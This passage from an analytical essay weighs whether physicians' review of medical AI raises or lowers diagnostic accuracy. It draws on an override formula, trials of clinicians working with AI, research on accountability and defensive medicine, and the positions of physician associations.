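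Two of the four authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist with investments in Curai and OpenAI. The other two are at the University of Pennsylvania, where Ezekiel Emanuel is a physician and bioethicist and Abe Baker-Butler is a research fellow. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for publishing them. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that this one's central claim is plausible anyway. The financial interests are a reason to look closely at which studies the authors accepted and which they set aside, but they don't affect the argument about supervision, which anyone can check with arithmetic.

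### How supervision can lower accuracy

In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel explains that physicians who correct a system that is right 99.9 percent of the time can also introduce errors, and that the better the system gets, the more likely a correction is to be wrong.

To make this precise, let a be the probability that the AI is right. Suppose the physician overturns a share f of its correct answers and repairs a share c of its errors. The accuracy of hybrid care is then

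a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The first term is the correct answers that survive the physician's review, and the second is the errors that the physician fixes. Oversight helps only if this total is greater than a, which means that (1 − a)c > af, or

c / f > a / (1 − a)

When a = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9, so the physician must fix wrong answers at more than 9 times the rate at which they spoil correct ones. When a = 0.99, it must be more than 99 times the rate.

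If an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a physician overturns 60 of its correct answers and fixes 30 of its 100 errors, the number of right answers falls from 900 to 870. The physician has a real ability to tell errors from correct answers, since he or she is four and a half times as likely to fix an error as to overturn a correct answer. But correct answers outnumber errors nine to one, so the physician would have to be nine times as likely to fix an error just to break even. The physician may also overrate his or her own work, because 30 patients were saved from the AI's mistakes and the 60 whose correct answers were overturned may never find out.

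Oversight could still raise accuracy, however good the system was, if physicians overruled the system only when their own answers were more likely to be right. They could do this even if they were worse diagnosticians than the system overall. Whether they can tell when to disagree is Meehl's question about the broken leg again, and answering it requires data.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published enough of their counts to fill in the formula. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided, then saw the answers and cited sources of an AI system called CORA and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and only one physician did worse with CORA's help.

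CORA alone, however, would have answered 644 of the 736 questions correctly, or 87.5 percent. The physicians ended up wrong on 67 of those 644 questions and right on 31 of the 92 that CORA got wrong, which left them with 608 right answers. So f was about 10 percent and c about 34 percent. They corrected CORA's errors at a little over three times the rate at which they lost its correct answers, but at CORA's level of accuracy they needed to do so at seven times the rate to match its score. In 61 of the 67 cases counted as overturning a correct answer, the physician had started with a wrong answer and declined CORA's correction.

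These were exam questions, and everyone read the same text. A dermatologist in a clinic can look at and touch the skin, and might know things that the system does not. The study also used a fairly weak model that a hospital could run on its own computers. When CORA used GPT-5, it answered 93 percent of a larger set of such questions correctly, and at that accuracy the physicians' ratio would have to exceed 13.

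### Errors that matter more than others

The formula weights all errors equally, but some medical errors do more harm than others. In the example of 1,000 cases, let r be the average harm of an error the physician repairs and s the average harm of one the physician introduces. Oversight reduces total harm when 30r > 60s, or r > 2s. If the 30 repaired errors were needless pancreas operations and the 60 new ones were extra scans of harmless growths, hybrid care with 870 right answers would be far better for patients than AI alone with 900. If the 60 new errors were missed cancers, hybrid care would be much worse than the count suggests.

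This is the same point illustrated by B and C in the discussion of the treatment threshold, and it is the best available reply to Emanuel and colleagues on irreversible decisions. They have shown that oversight can lower the number of right answers. Whether it increases harm depends on which answers physicians change, and the studies in this section rarely report that. Chanda and colleagues do warn that a higher average can hide the more dangerous kind of error, in which a physician abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. In their study, physicians did this 23 times and corrected a wrong answer 110 times.

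A hospital could also let physicians override the system only where their errors would do the least harm. It might let a surgeon stop an operation that the system recommends but not start one that it recommends against. Any error the surgeon introduced would then be a delayed or missed operation. Such an error does little harm when a tumor is growing slowly and another scan is due in three months, but it may be fatal when the tumor is growing fast, so the rule would be a mistake in those cases.

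### Experiments on people working with AI

Emanuel and colleagues rest their general claim mainly on a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis combines tests with different scoring by using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23).

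The average combines two opposite effects. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding them lowered its performance (g = −0.54). Two experiments with the same design and equally accurate AIs show both effects. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with help from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

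According to epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies had used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the experiments collected in 2024 are older still, and most of them did not involve generative AI, so anyone who rejects the meta-analysis as out of date should also hesitate to rely on those experiments.

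Newer evidence addresses much of this weakness. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze experiments with generative AI. Its October 2026 run covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. Still, two nearly separate sets of studies, on different kinds of AI, found the same overall pattern.

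Medicine seems to follow the general pattern. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies, which found that AI usually helped clinicians, but that clinician-AI teams outperformed either one alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

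*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known single trial, randomly gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. The University of Virginia reports average scores of 76.3 percent with the model and 73.7 percent without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model by itself scored more than 92 percent. The researchers included Parsons and Rodman, the physicians who hold that AI cannot own outcomes, so some of those who argue that a human must answer for decisions have seen how little a human can add. The models are now much stronger, but the pattern has persisted. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians consulted an AI either before or after forming their own view. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, but neither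 clearly beat the AI alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnostic reasoning (Goh and colleagues) | 73.7% | over 92% | 76.3% |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

Pathology matters more to the pancreas patient, since a pathologist's reading of a biopsy often decides whether a surgeon operates. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3 percent, while the pathologists' final diagnosis was wrong in 460, or 8.7 percent. The pathologists must therefore have rejected at least 340 correct answers from the AI.

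### Combinations without a veto

Other research, by contrast, supports combining human and AI judgment. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study in which a clinician and one language model together were more accurate than either alone. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on simulated teams that drew on more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups of AI models outperformed 85 percent of the human diagnosticians on average, but when the AI failed, a human had often made the correct diagnosis.

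The most likely explanation for the conflict is the difference in who or what made the final decision. In more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, a person made the decision after seeing the AI's output. The simulated teams pooled separate answers, so no physician had to judge when to trust the AI. People and AI models make different mistakes, and pooling can cancel some of them. If this explanation is right, physicians know things that would improve a diagnosis, but some of the benefit is lost when they have to decide for themselves whether to overrule the AI.

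That result casts some doubt on premise 4. A hospital that wanted the most accurate diagnosis might ask the physician for an independent opinion, combine it with the AI's using a formula, and act on the output. The physician would contribute to every case without controlling the decision, so it would be odd to hold the physician accountable for the outcome.

The surgeon and the AI could also divide the work. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this finding is exploratory and could reflect other features of those experiments. Premises 1 and 2 suggest that the system should estimate the chance of cancer and the surgeon should find out how the patient weighs death against lasting illness. The surgeon would then have no reason to dispute the system's 30 percent estimate, except in a rare "broken leg" case, where the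 surgeon knows a decisive fact that the system lacks.

### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

Two opposite tendencies could explain why physicians fall short of the required ratio. The first is algorithm aversion, which raises f in the formula. People distrust and override an algorithm's advice, even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, this aversion appears in about three quarters of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. The second is automation bias, or going along with the machine's errors, which lowers c.

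Only algorithm aversion can make hybrid care worse than AI alone. A physician with complete automation bias accepts every AI recommendation, so f and c are both zero and hybrid accuracy equals a, the accuracy of AI alone. Supervision by such a physician is pointless but does not reduce accuracy. The two tendencies therefore do not compound each other's harm, although critics of human oversight sometimes cite them as if they did.

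Physicians can misjudge when to trust AI. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians trusted incorrect outputs and distrusted correct ones, and that they made both errors less often with a system that used tools in a way they could check.

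Qazi and colleagues tested automation bias in a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in gave an average score of 84.9 percent to physicians given sound recommendations and 73.3 percent to those given flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the model.

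The loss on the three flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points, because the average includes three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The physicians' training in critical evaluation did not prevent this loss.

But the trial also provides some evidence for oversight. Physicians with flawed advice still named the correct diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the other physicians. Assuming again that the groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the physicians with flawed advice were right more than half the time on the cases where the AI was wrong. If the planted errors concerned the leading diagnosis, copying the AI's answers could have produced the right diagnosis in only three of the six cases. Human review is very valuable with a system that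 bad. Emanuel and colleagues would agree, since their argument applies only to systems that are already better than physicians.

"Automation bias" may not be the right name for what happened, either. Someone who usually gets good advice from a source has reason to trust it, so following wrong advice that researchers planted is a mistake but not necessarily a bias. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Michelle Mello put a similar case to the physician Robert Wachter. She asked whether it is fair for a physician to be sued when an AI goes wrong, if it was right the previous 20 times and the physician had learned to trust it.

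In data from Chanda and colleagues, physicians who began with the right answer kept it 64.6 percent of the time when CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues argue that the figure would have been close to zero if physicians had deferred indiscriminately. The appearance of evidence misled physicians. They kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of CORA's citations supported its wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that a citation did. The numbers are small and the citations were not assigned at random, but the results suggest that showing physicians the AI's sources can replace careful review instead of aiding it.

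### The loss of skill

The quality of oversight may also fall over time. Physicians who rely on AI for a task get less practice at it and can lose their skill, which is called deskilling. Medical Economics reports that researchers have already documented deskilling among endoscopists who used AI-assisted colonoscopy. In the formula, deskilling lowers c, because a physician who can no longer make the diagnosis unaided will correct fewer errors. It may also raise f if the physician's confidence declines more slowly than their skill.

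At a conference that Tanner covered, Eric Poon of Duke Health asked what would happen to clinicians at the bedside once AI could diagnose difficult cases better and more cheaply. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, was less worried. Older surgeons once feared that colleagues trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade said that 15 or 20 years later, they rarely need to, because the newer techniques can deal with the complications.

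That is a good answer if the aim is to treat patients well, but less so if the physician's job is to check the machine, because checking requires the skill that the machine has replaced. Emanuel and colleagues use deskilling as a reason to expect AI's advantage over physicians to grow, but it is also a reason to be careful about when to remove physicians. Hybrid care erodes their skill, but autonomous AI would leave them with hardly any practice, and the skill could not be restored quickly if the change later had to be reversed. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will still need doctors who can manage without AI during a power failure or a cyberattack, but he did not say how those doctors would maintain their skills.

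### Whether better answers are better care

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* argues that the five tasks are processes, whereas patients care about outcomes. Hospitals have spent decades measuring processes to improve quality, and have learned that a better score doesn't always mean healthier patients. Ranji's main example is the Kenyan trial, where better documentation did not reduce treatment failure. He wants comparisons in real clinics that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience before anyone replaces clinicians.

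Ranji is right that Emanuel and colleagues have not shown better outcomes, and Emanuel concedes that few of the studies took place in real clinical situations. But the physicians' side also lacks good outcome data for the arrangement it prefers, hybrid care. Hybrid care did not show a benefit when the Kenyan clinicians used AI as an aid and kept control of the decision.

Wachter, who wrote a book on AI in health care, expects the best care to come from physicians with AI and calls care by AI alone medicine's "economy class." But he agrees with much of the *JAMA* argument. He accepts that AI will often outperform physicians when given a tidy set of facts, and that physicians who intervene may get in the way. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler that makes clear where they and Wachter disagree.

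The first disagreement is about whether patients can give an AI the facts it needs. Wachter cited an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues in which laypeople who described a case to an AI got much worse diagnoses than the AI produced from a written summary. He argued that patients usually don't know which details matter. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the laypeople were describing someone else's symptoms. One of them reduced the worst headache of a person's life to a "bad headache," which someone who had that headache would be very unlikely to do. The reply is fair, but it does not show that frightened or confused patients describe their own symptoms well.

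Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, and a physician with access to the recommendation then saw the patient. The physicians' own recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is stronger evidence than any written case, because nobody had prepared the facts for the AI. But it is weaker evidence about supervision than Emanuel and Baker-Butler suggest, because the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations.

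An anonymous commenter on Prasad's essay offers an explanation for the whole pattern of hybrid failure. In most of these experiments, an expert has already assembled the case and checked its facts, so the physician has nothing to correct. Real records contain old mistakes that staff copy from one note to the next, and the commenter claims to have seen one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. If physicians mainly contribute by noticing wrong facts, experiments with correct facts will make them look useless. In the formula, c would then be much higher in a clinic than in a test. How much higher is unknown, and future systems may also learn to find these contradictions.

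The second disagreement is about what physicians do besides diagnosis and treatment. Wachter compares them to a doorman. Someone who thinks the job is only opening the door will install an automatic one and discover later what else the doorman did. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, while physicians misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. This rebuts the claim that keeping physicians is harmless, but leaves open how much the other parts of the job are worth and whether the same physician has to do them. Prasad suggests that a nurse with a good bedside manner, working alongside an AI, could do much of the comforting in cancer care.

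The formula also cannot supply the correct answer for the pancreas patient, and researchers need that answer to tell whether a physician has spoiled it. For prescribing, Emanuel and colleagues use agreement with guidelines. If researchers scored surgical decisions the same way, under a guideline that favored surgery, they would count a surgeon's advice against it as an error, even for a patient with a 30 percent chance of cancer and a threshold of 50 percent. The answer key for o1-preview's management cases has the same problem. Researchers cannot measure how often physicians spoil such decisions until they ask the patients first and score each decision against what they said.

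## The argument that a clinician must answer for the decision

Decisions like the pancreas patient's have no known correct answer to check against. For that reason, the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue in an October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the clinician's lasting role is to accept the risk of acting under uncertainty and to answer for the decision afterward. They accept that AI diagnoses well. Rodman co-led the April study in *Science* that found OpenAI's models outperformed physicians, and he has done unrelated work for Google. Parsons has no financial interest in the subject.

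Their first claim, according to UVA Research News, is that managing a patient can't be reduced to a correct answer, because choosing a treatment, a test or a follow-up plan means choosing which risks the patient should accept. This doesn't show that AI manages patients badly. A decision with several acceptable answers still has many unacceptable ones, such as sending the pancreas patient home with no further scan, and experts agreed on good management in the written cases where o1-preview scored 89 percent.

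Parsons and Rodman point out that guidelines rest on trials, and that patients often differ from the people in those trials. A patient may have several illnesses at once, or want something other than what the trial measured. In such cases, it is often good medicine to depart from the guideline, and someone must answer for the departure.

Suppose a guideline recommends surgery for growths like the pancreas patient's. A surgeon might depart from it because the patient has heart failure and the trials excluded such patients. The surgeon is then predicting whether the patient would survive the operation, and a system with thousands of similar records may predict that better. Meehl's doubt about clinicians who think a case is exceptional fully applies here. Alternatively, the surgeon might depart from the guideline because the patient would rather have two good years than five with severe digestive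 problems, a reason that other patients' records don't contain.

Someone must answer for a departure from a guideline, probably because a justified departure and a mistake look the same from outside. In both cases, the guideline recommended surgery and the patient did not have it. Only the reasons distinguish them, so a hospital that lets its staff depart from guidelines needs someone who can give those reasons. A surgeon who follows a guideline and operates on a patient it does not fit has also made a choice, and should have to explain it.

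The third claim is about motive. Parsons and Rodman write that a clinician who has to face the consequences "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose," and that one who expects to see the patient again also thinks about how to preserve the relationship if things go badly. These motives do not always lead to better decisions. The prospect of another appointment can make a doctor more honest about risks, but it can also lead a doctor to prescribe an antibiotic that the patient wants and does not need. This incentive is also weakest for many irreversible decisions. A family doctor who changes a blood pressure tablet will see the patient next month, while an intensive care physician who withdraws life support may not even see the family again.

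Finally, Parsons and Rodman hold that ownership "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. This is the most demanding part of their argument, and it rules out much of what a hospital might count as oversight. A physician who approves AI recommendations without thinking about them may be punished for the bad ones, but on this account owns none of them. The condition also seems to conflict with the arithmetic of Emanuel and colleagues, since a physician who reasons independently will sometimes overrule a system that was right. Parsons and Rodman can avoid most of this conflict if the clinician reasons about what the patient values and leaves the probabilities to the system. That division of work fits their expectation that AI will keep improving the information behind decisions.

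Parsons and Rodman conclude that AI "cannot take ownership of what happens next." The reason may be that software has nothing to lose, but the company that sells it and the hospital that runs it have plenty to lose. Parsons and Rodman therefore need the more specific claim that whoever reasons about the patient should also bear the consequences. A company has a stake in the outcome, but the system does the reasoning. Experiments can help to show whether that separation makes decisions worse.

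### An experiment on responsibility

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, came close to testing this argument. They recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform, randomly assigned them to four groups, and analyzed the answers of the 96 who passed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult. After giving a first diagnosis, the physician saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and explanation, and could change the answer if the two diagnoses differed.

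Before starting, three of the four groups read a statement of how responsibility was divided between clinicians and the AI's developers, and they saw a matching prompt during the cases. One group had full responsibility, and another shared it equally with the developers. In the third, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic responsibility," reminders appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group saw no statement or prompts. Each group had 24 physicians who diagnosed ten cases each, for a total of 240 final diagnoses per group.

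| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Correct diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 142 | 0.150 |
| Full | 0.596 | 143 | 0.193 |
| Equal | 0.496 | 119 | 0.383 |
| Prompts at disagreement | 0.717 | 172 | 0.040 |

The physicians with full responsibility were in the position closest to the one Parsons and Rodman recommend, and they got one more case right than the control group. The sample was small, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 9 points worse to 10 points better. The consequences were also imaginary, so the physicians didn't face real patient complaints or action by a licensing board. Each case had one correct diagnosis, whereas Parsons and Rodman are discussing management. The result is therefore weak evidence against the value of having a stake in the decision.

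Sharing responsibility may have done harm. The equal group was about 10 points less accurate than the control group, a borderline result that could be due to chance, and its confidence matched its accuracy much less closely. Liu and Wu suggest that people try less hard when responsibility is shared, though they did not measure whether participants felt less responsible. If they are right, Parsons and Rodman have some support, because splitting responsibility could make physicians careless even if concentrating it does not make them better.

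The group that received prompts when the two diagnoses conflicted did best, with a lead of 12.5 points over the control group (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Liu and Wu attribute this to well-timed accountability, but a well-timed interruption alone may explain it. Any message that appears when two diagnoses conflict gives the physician a reason to look at the case again. A neutral reminder, such as "Please compare both diagnoses with the test results", might have worked equally well. Testing this would require a fifth group that received such a reminder at the same moment.

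Some other results also fit the simpler explanation. If feeling accountable had produced the improvement, telling physicians that they were fully responsible should have produced some of it too. Physicians who saw prompts at points of disagreement also took less credit for the diagnoses than those told they were fully responsible, which is odd if the prompts had made them believe the decision was theirs.

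The prompts may have improved physicians' judgment about when to give way. First diagnoses were about equally accurate in all four groups. The equal group and the group with prompts at disagreement changed their answers at similar rates, both more often than the control group, but the group with prompts finished with 53 more correct diagnoses than the equal group. Hybrid care depends on knowing which corrections to accept. A hospital could use such prompts without settling who is accountable, although Liu and Wu warn that physicians might start to ignore them over time.

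### When accountability improves judgment

Psychologists had already studied accountability outside medicine for decades. In a typical experiment, researchers tell some participants that they will have to justify their judgments to another person, and tell the rest that their answers are anonymous. In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that the effect varied a great deal with the kind of accountability.

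Accountability made people think harder and more self-critically when they learned they would be held accountable before forming an opinion and did not know what their audience believed. The audience also had to be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgments. Under other conditions the results were often disappointing. People who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to shift their views toward it, and those who had already committed themselves to a view tended to look for arguments to defend it. Accountability could also make some errors worse, because people who expected to justify themselves sometimes gave more weight to irrelevant details or preferred whichever option was easiest to defend.

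Surgeons face both kinds of accountability. At a departmental review, colleagues who know the field ask how the surgeon reached the decision, which is fairly close to the favorable conditions. A lawsuit starts from a bad outcome, and a jury of laypeople may have to decide whether the surgeon should have foreseen it.

In their commentary, Parsons and Rodman want clinicians to answer for the result, but Lerner and Tetlock found that people generally judge better when they answer for their reasoning. People who answer for results are more likely to persist with a failing plan, because abandoning it would mean admitting the mistake. Results are also a poor guide to whether a decision was right. If a patient has a 30 percent chance of cancer and the threshold for operating is 20 percent, the surgeon is right to operate, yet 70 of every 100 such patients will turn out not to have had cancer. A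 surgeon who answers for results would have to explain those 70 operations as if they were errors. Parsons and Rodman's argument would be stronger if they asked clinicians to answer for how they decided.

Lerner and Tetlock's review gives another reason to doubt that accountability produced Liu and Wu's best result. According to the review, reminding physicians of their responsibility after they have settled on a diagnosis should encourage them to defend it. But the physicians who got reminders when a disagreement arose changed their minds more often.

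### Defensive medicine

In medicine, choosing what is easiest to justify is called defensive medicine. It means ordering tests or treatments, or avoiding certain patients, mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. In a survey that David Studdert and colleagues published in 2005, 93 percent of 824 Pennsylvania physicians in high-risk specialties said they practiced it. Over the previous three years, 42 percent had restricted their work, for instance by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated problems. Pennsylvania was in a malpractice insurance crisis at the time, and physicians who wanted the law changed had a reason to exaggerate.

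Studies of what physicians did found smaller effects. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, a 1996 paper by the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, compared the treatment of elderly American heart patients across states. In states that passed laws directly reducing liability, hospital spending fell by 5 to 9 percent, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. *Defensive Medicine*, a 2019 study by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, examined US military hospitals, where service members on active duty could not sue over their care but other patients could. Those who could not sue got about 5 percent less intensive hospital care, and the study found no sign that they did worse.

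In both studies, some of the care that physicians gave under legal pressure apparently did nothing for patients. Other evidence suggests that liability made some doctors more careful. In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Janet Currie and W. Bentley MacLeod studied American births from 1989 to 2001. When some states stopped making one defendant pay another's share of the damages, doctors could no longer count on a wealthier hospital to cover their share, and cesarean sections and complications of labor fell. Both rose in states that capped damages for pain and suffering, which reduced what doctors stood to lose.

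The treatment threshold helps to explain how a stake can work in both directions. Let M be the cost to the surgeon personally of missing a cancer, in lawsuits, reputation or guilt, and let N be the personal cost of operating on a patient who turns out to be healthy. A surgeon who counts these along with the patient's benefit B and harm C will operate when

p > (C + N) / (B + C + M + N)

For the patient who thinks the lasting illness is as bad as death, B and C are both 1 and the threshold should be 0.50. If the surgeon would suffer a loss of M = 2 from a missed cancer and none from a needless operation, the threshold falls to 0.25. The system's estimate of 0.30 exceeds this, so the surgeon operates on someone whose own values favor waiting.

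The clinician's stake leaves the threshold correct only if the ratio of M to N equals the ratio of B to C. No single set of legal rules can ensure this for every patient, because the ratio of B to C can be 4 to 1 for one patient and 1 to 1 for another with the same scan. A system with no stake has an advantage here because it can apply each patient's threshold unchanged.

However, the formula leaves out effort, which is where having a stake is most likely to help. Somebody has to check that the scan belongs to the right patient and ask what that patient fears most. A surgeon who will have to face the family has more reason to do both properly. Parsons and Rodman may be right about that even if fear of blame also distorts what the surgeon does with the answers.

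### What patients are owed

Most of this evidence concerns whether accountability leads to better decisions. Someone could accept that it doesn't and still think that patients are owed an answer. Suppose two hospitals get identical results. At the first, a family asks why the surgeon removed part of a healthy pancreas, and the person who made the decision explains it, takes their questions and may face consequences if the reasons were bad. At the second, a family asks the same question and is told that the system that made the decision is right more often than any surgeon. That may be a good defense of the hospital's policy, but it doesn't explain the decision about their relative. Many people would think that the second hospital owed the family that explanation, even though its results were just as good.

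Parsons and Rodman rely on both arguments without separating them. The distinction matters most if AI turns out to be better at managing patients as well as diagnosing them. Since management often has no single correct answer, "better" would have to mean that patients end up better off by their own standards. The results on written management cases are impressive, but they don't show that yet. If AI did manage patients better, the argument from better decisions would fail for those decisions, because its only reason for requiring a clinician with a stake is that patients benefit, and they would benefit more without one. The claim that patients are owed an answer would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on who decides better. Parsons and Rodman say that no degree of diagnostic accuracy would let a doctor delegate this work to AI. If AI became better at management too, their position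 would have to rest on the claim that patients are owed an answer.

The argument can survive objections without outweighing every other consideration. If requiring a clinician to make the final decision led to two extra deaths in every thousand operations, the families of those two patients would also be owed an explanation, and it would be hard to tell them that the requirement was there so that someone could answer to them. It is not obvious how many such deaths, if any, would be acceptable to keep the requirement.

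People can usually give up what others owe them. A surgeon does no wrong by leaving out the details of a prognosis if the patient has asked not to hear them. Similarly, the pancreas patient might want whichever arrangement offers the best chance of a good life, and not care whether a human answers for it. The claim that patients are owed a clinician who answers for the decision is therefore a good reason to offer one to everyone, but a much weaker reason to impose one on a patient who has thought about it and declined. An unconscious patient cannot decline, so the claim still fully applies in intensive care, unless a surrogate can waive it.

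Parsons and Rodman's own condition, that the owner of a decision must have reasoned about it, means that a clinician could not answer for a choice the AI had made. The clinician could still answer for relying on the system, as doctors already do with laboratory tests that they could not perform or fully explain. That is probably enough for a tablet that the patient can stop taking tomorrow, but it is less adequate for an irreversible operation. A surgeon who had talked with the patient about death and disability, and had helped to set the threshold, could tell the family why the operation was right for this person even if the probability came from a machine.

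### The positions of the physicians' associations

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, published its position on the ethics of AI in September 2026. The college bases its case partly on what patients are owed. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), it argues that AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate an individual's values over time, or form a therapeutic alliance. The claim about values is the weakest of the three, because a machine might be good at remembering what a patient has said over ten years, and many patients see a different doctor at each visit anyway.

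The college also argues from consequences. The epocrates summary of the paper, *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), describes deskilling as an ethical issue because patients are harmed when an automated system makes an error that the physician can no longer catch. The college wants autonomous AI to be rare, limited to simple, low-risk decisions, and always set up so that a clinician can step in. This is close to premise 5, since the limit depends on what is at risk and not on how accurate the system is. For all other decisions, the college says AI should "respect and promote — not replace — physician-independent clinical judgment," in the position statement reproduced in RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026). Emanuel and colleagues would object that correct answers are lost when physicians exercise independent judgment,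 and the summaries of the paper mention no reply to that.

The college cites survey data in which nearly 60 percent of Americans worried that AI would worsen their relationships with clinicians. This is relevant to what patients want, although a large minority were not worried. The college's earlier policy, which appears with Centor, Daneshvar and Pandita (2024) in *Annals On Call*, already held that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decision-making. It also held that developers must be accountable for how their models perform, so even then the college did not want physicians to answer for everything.

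In August 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American physicians, published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* with the Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit group. The framework lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians, including clinical judgment and the preservation of trust. The AMA says that the aim is not to keep every task physicians now perform, and that patients will continue to rely on them for the "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. The framework contains little argument for that last claim. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, made a more direct appeal to Axios, asking whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. He thought not, but the answer might depend on whether the physician or the LLM was more likely to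 recognize a heart attack.

Both associations have a professional interest in the outcome. The college has 163,000 members (ACP, 2026), who earn their living partly from decisions that it says AI should not make alone. Investors in AI have the opposite interest, and so do two of Emanuel's coauthors. These interests don't refute either side's argument, but they are a reason to check where its conclusion goes further than the argument supports.

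One such place is the word "physician." Parsons and Rodman say that a clinician must answer for the decision, but their argument doesn't require that clinician to have a medical degree. A nurse practitioner can also lose a license, reason about a case and expect to see the patient again. The AMA's framework allows other members of the care team to take over some work, but has physicians help decide which work. Its subtitle is "An Enduring Scope of Practice," and scope of practice is the legal term for what members of a licensed profession may do. The Digital Medicine Society (2026) circulated the agenda for the May meeting that preceded the framework. The agenda's first objective is to "articulate the enduring, non-delegable responsibilities of physicians," so the organizers had apparently decided in advance that such responsibilities exist.

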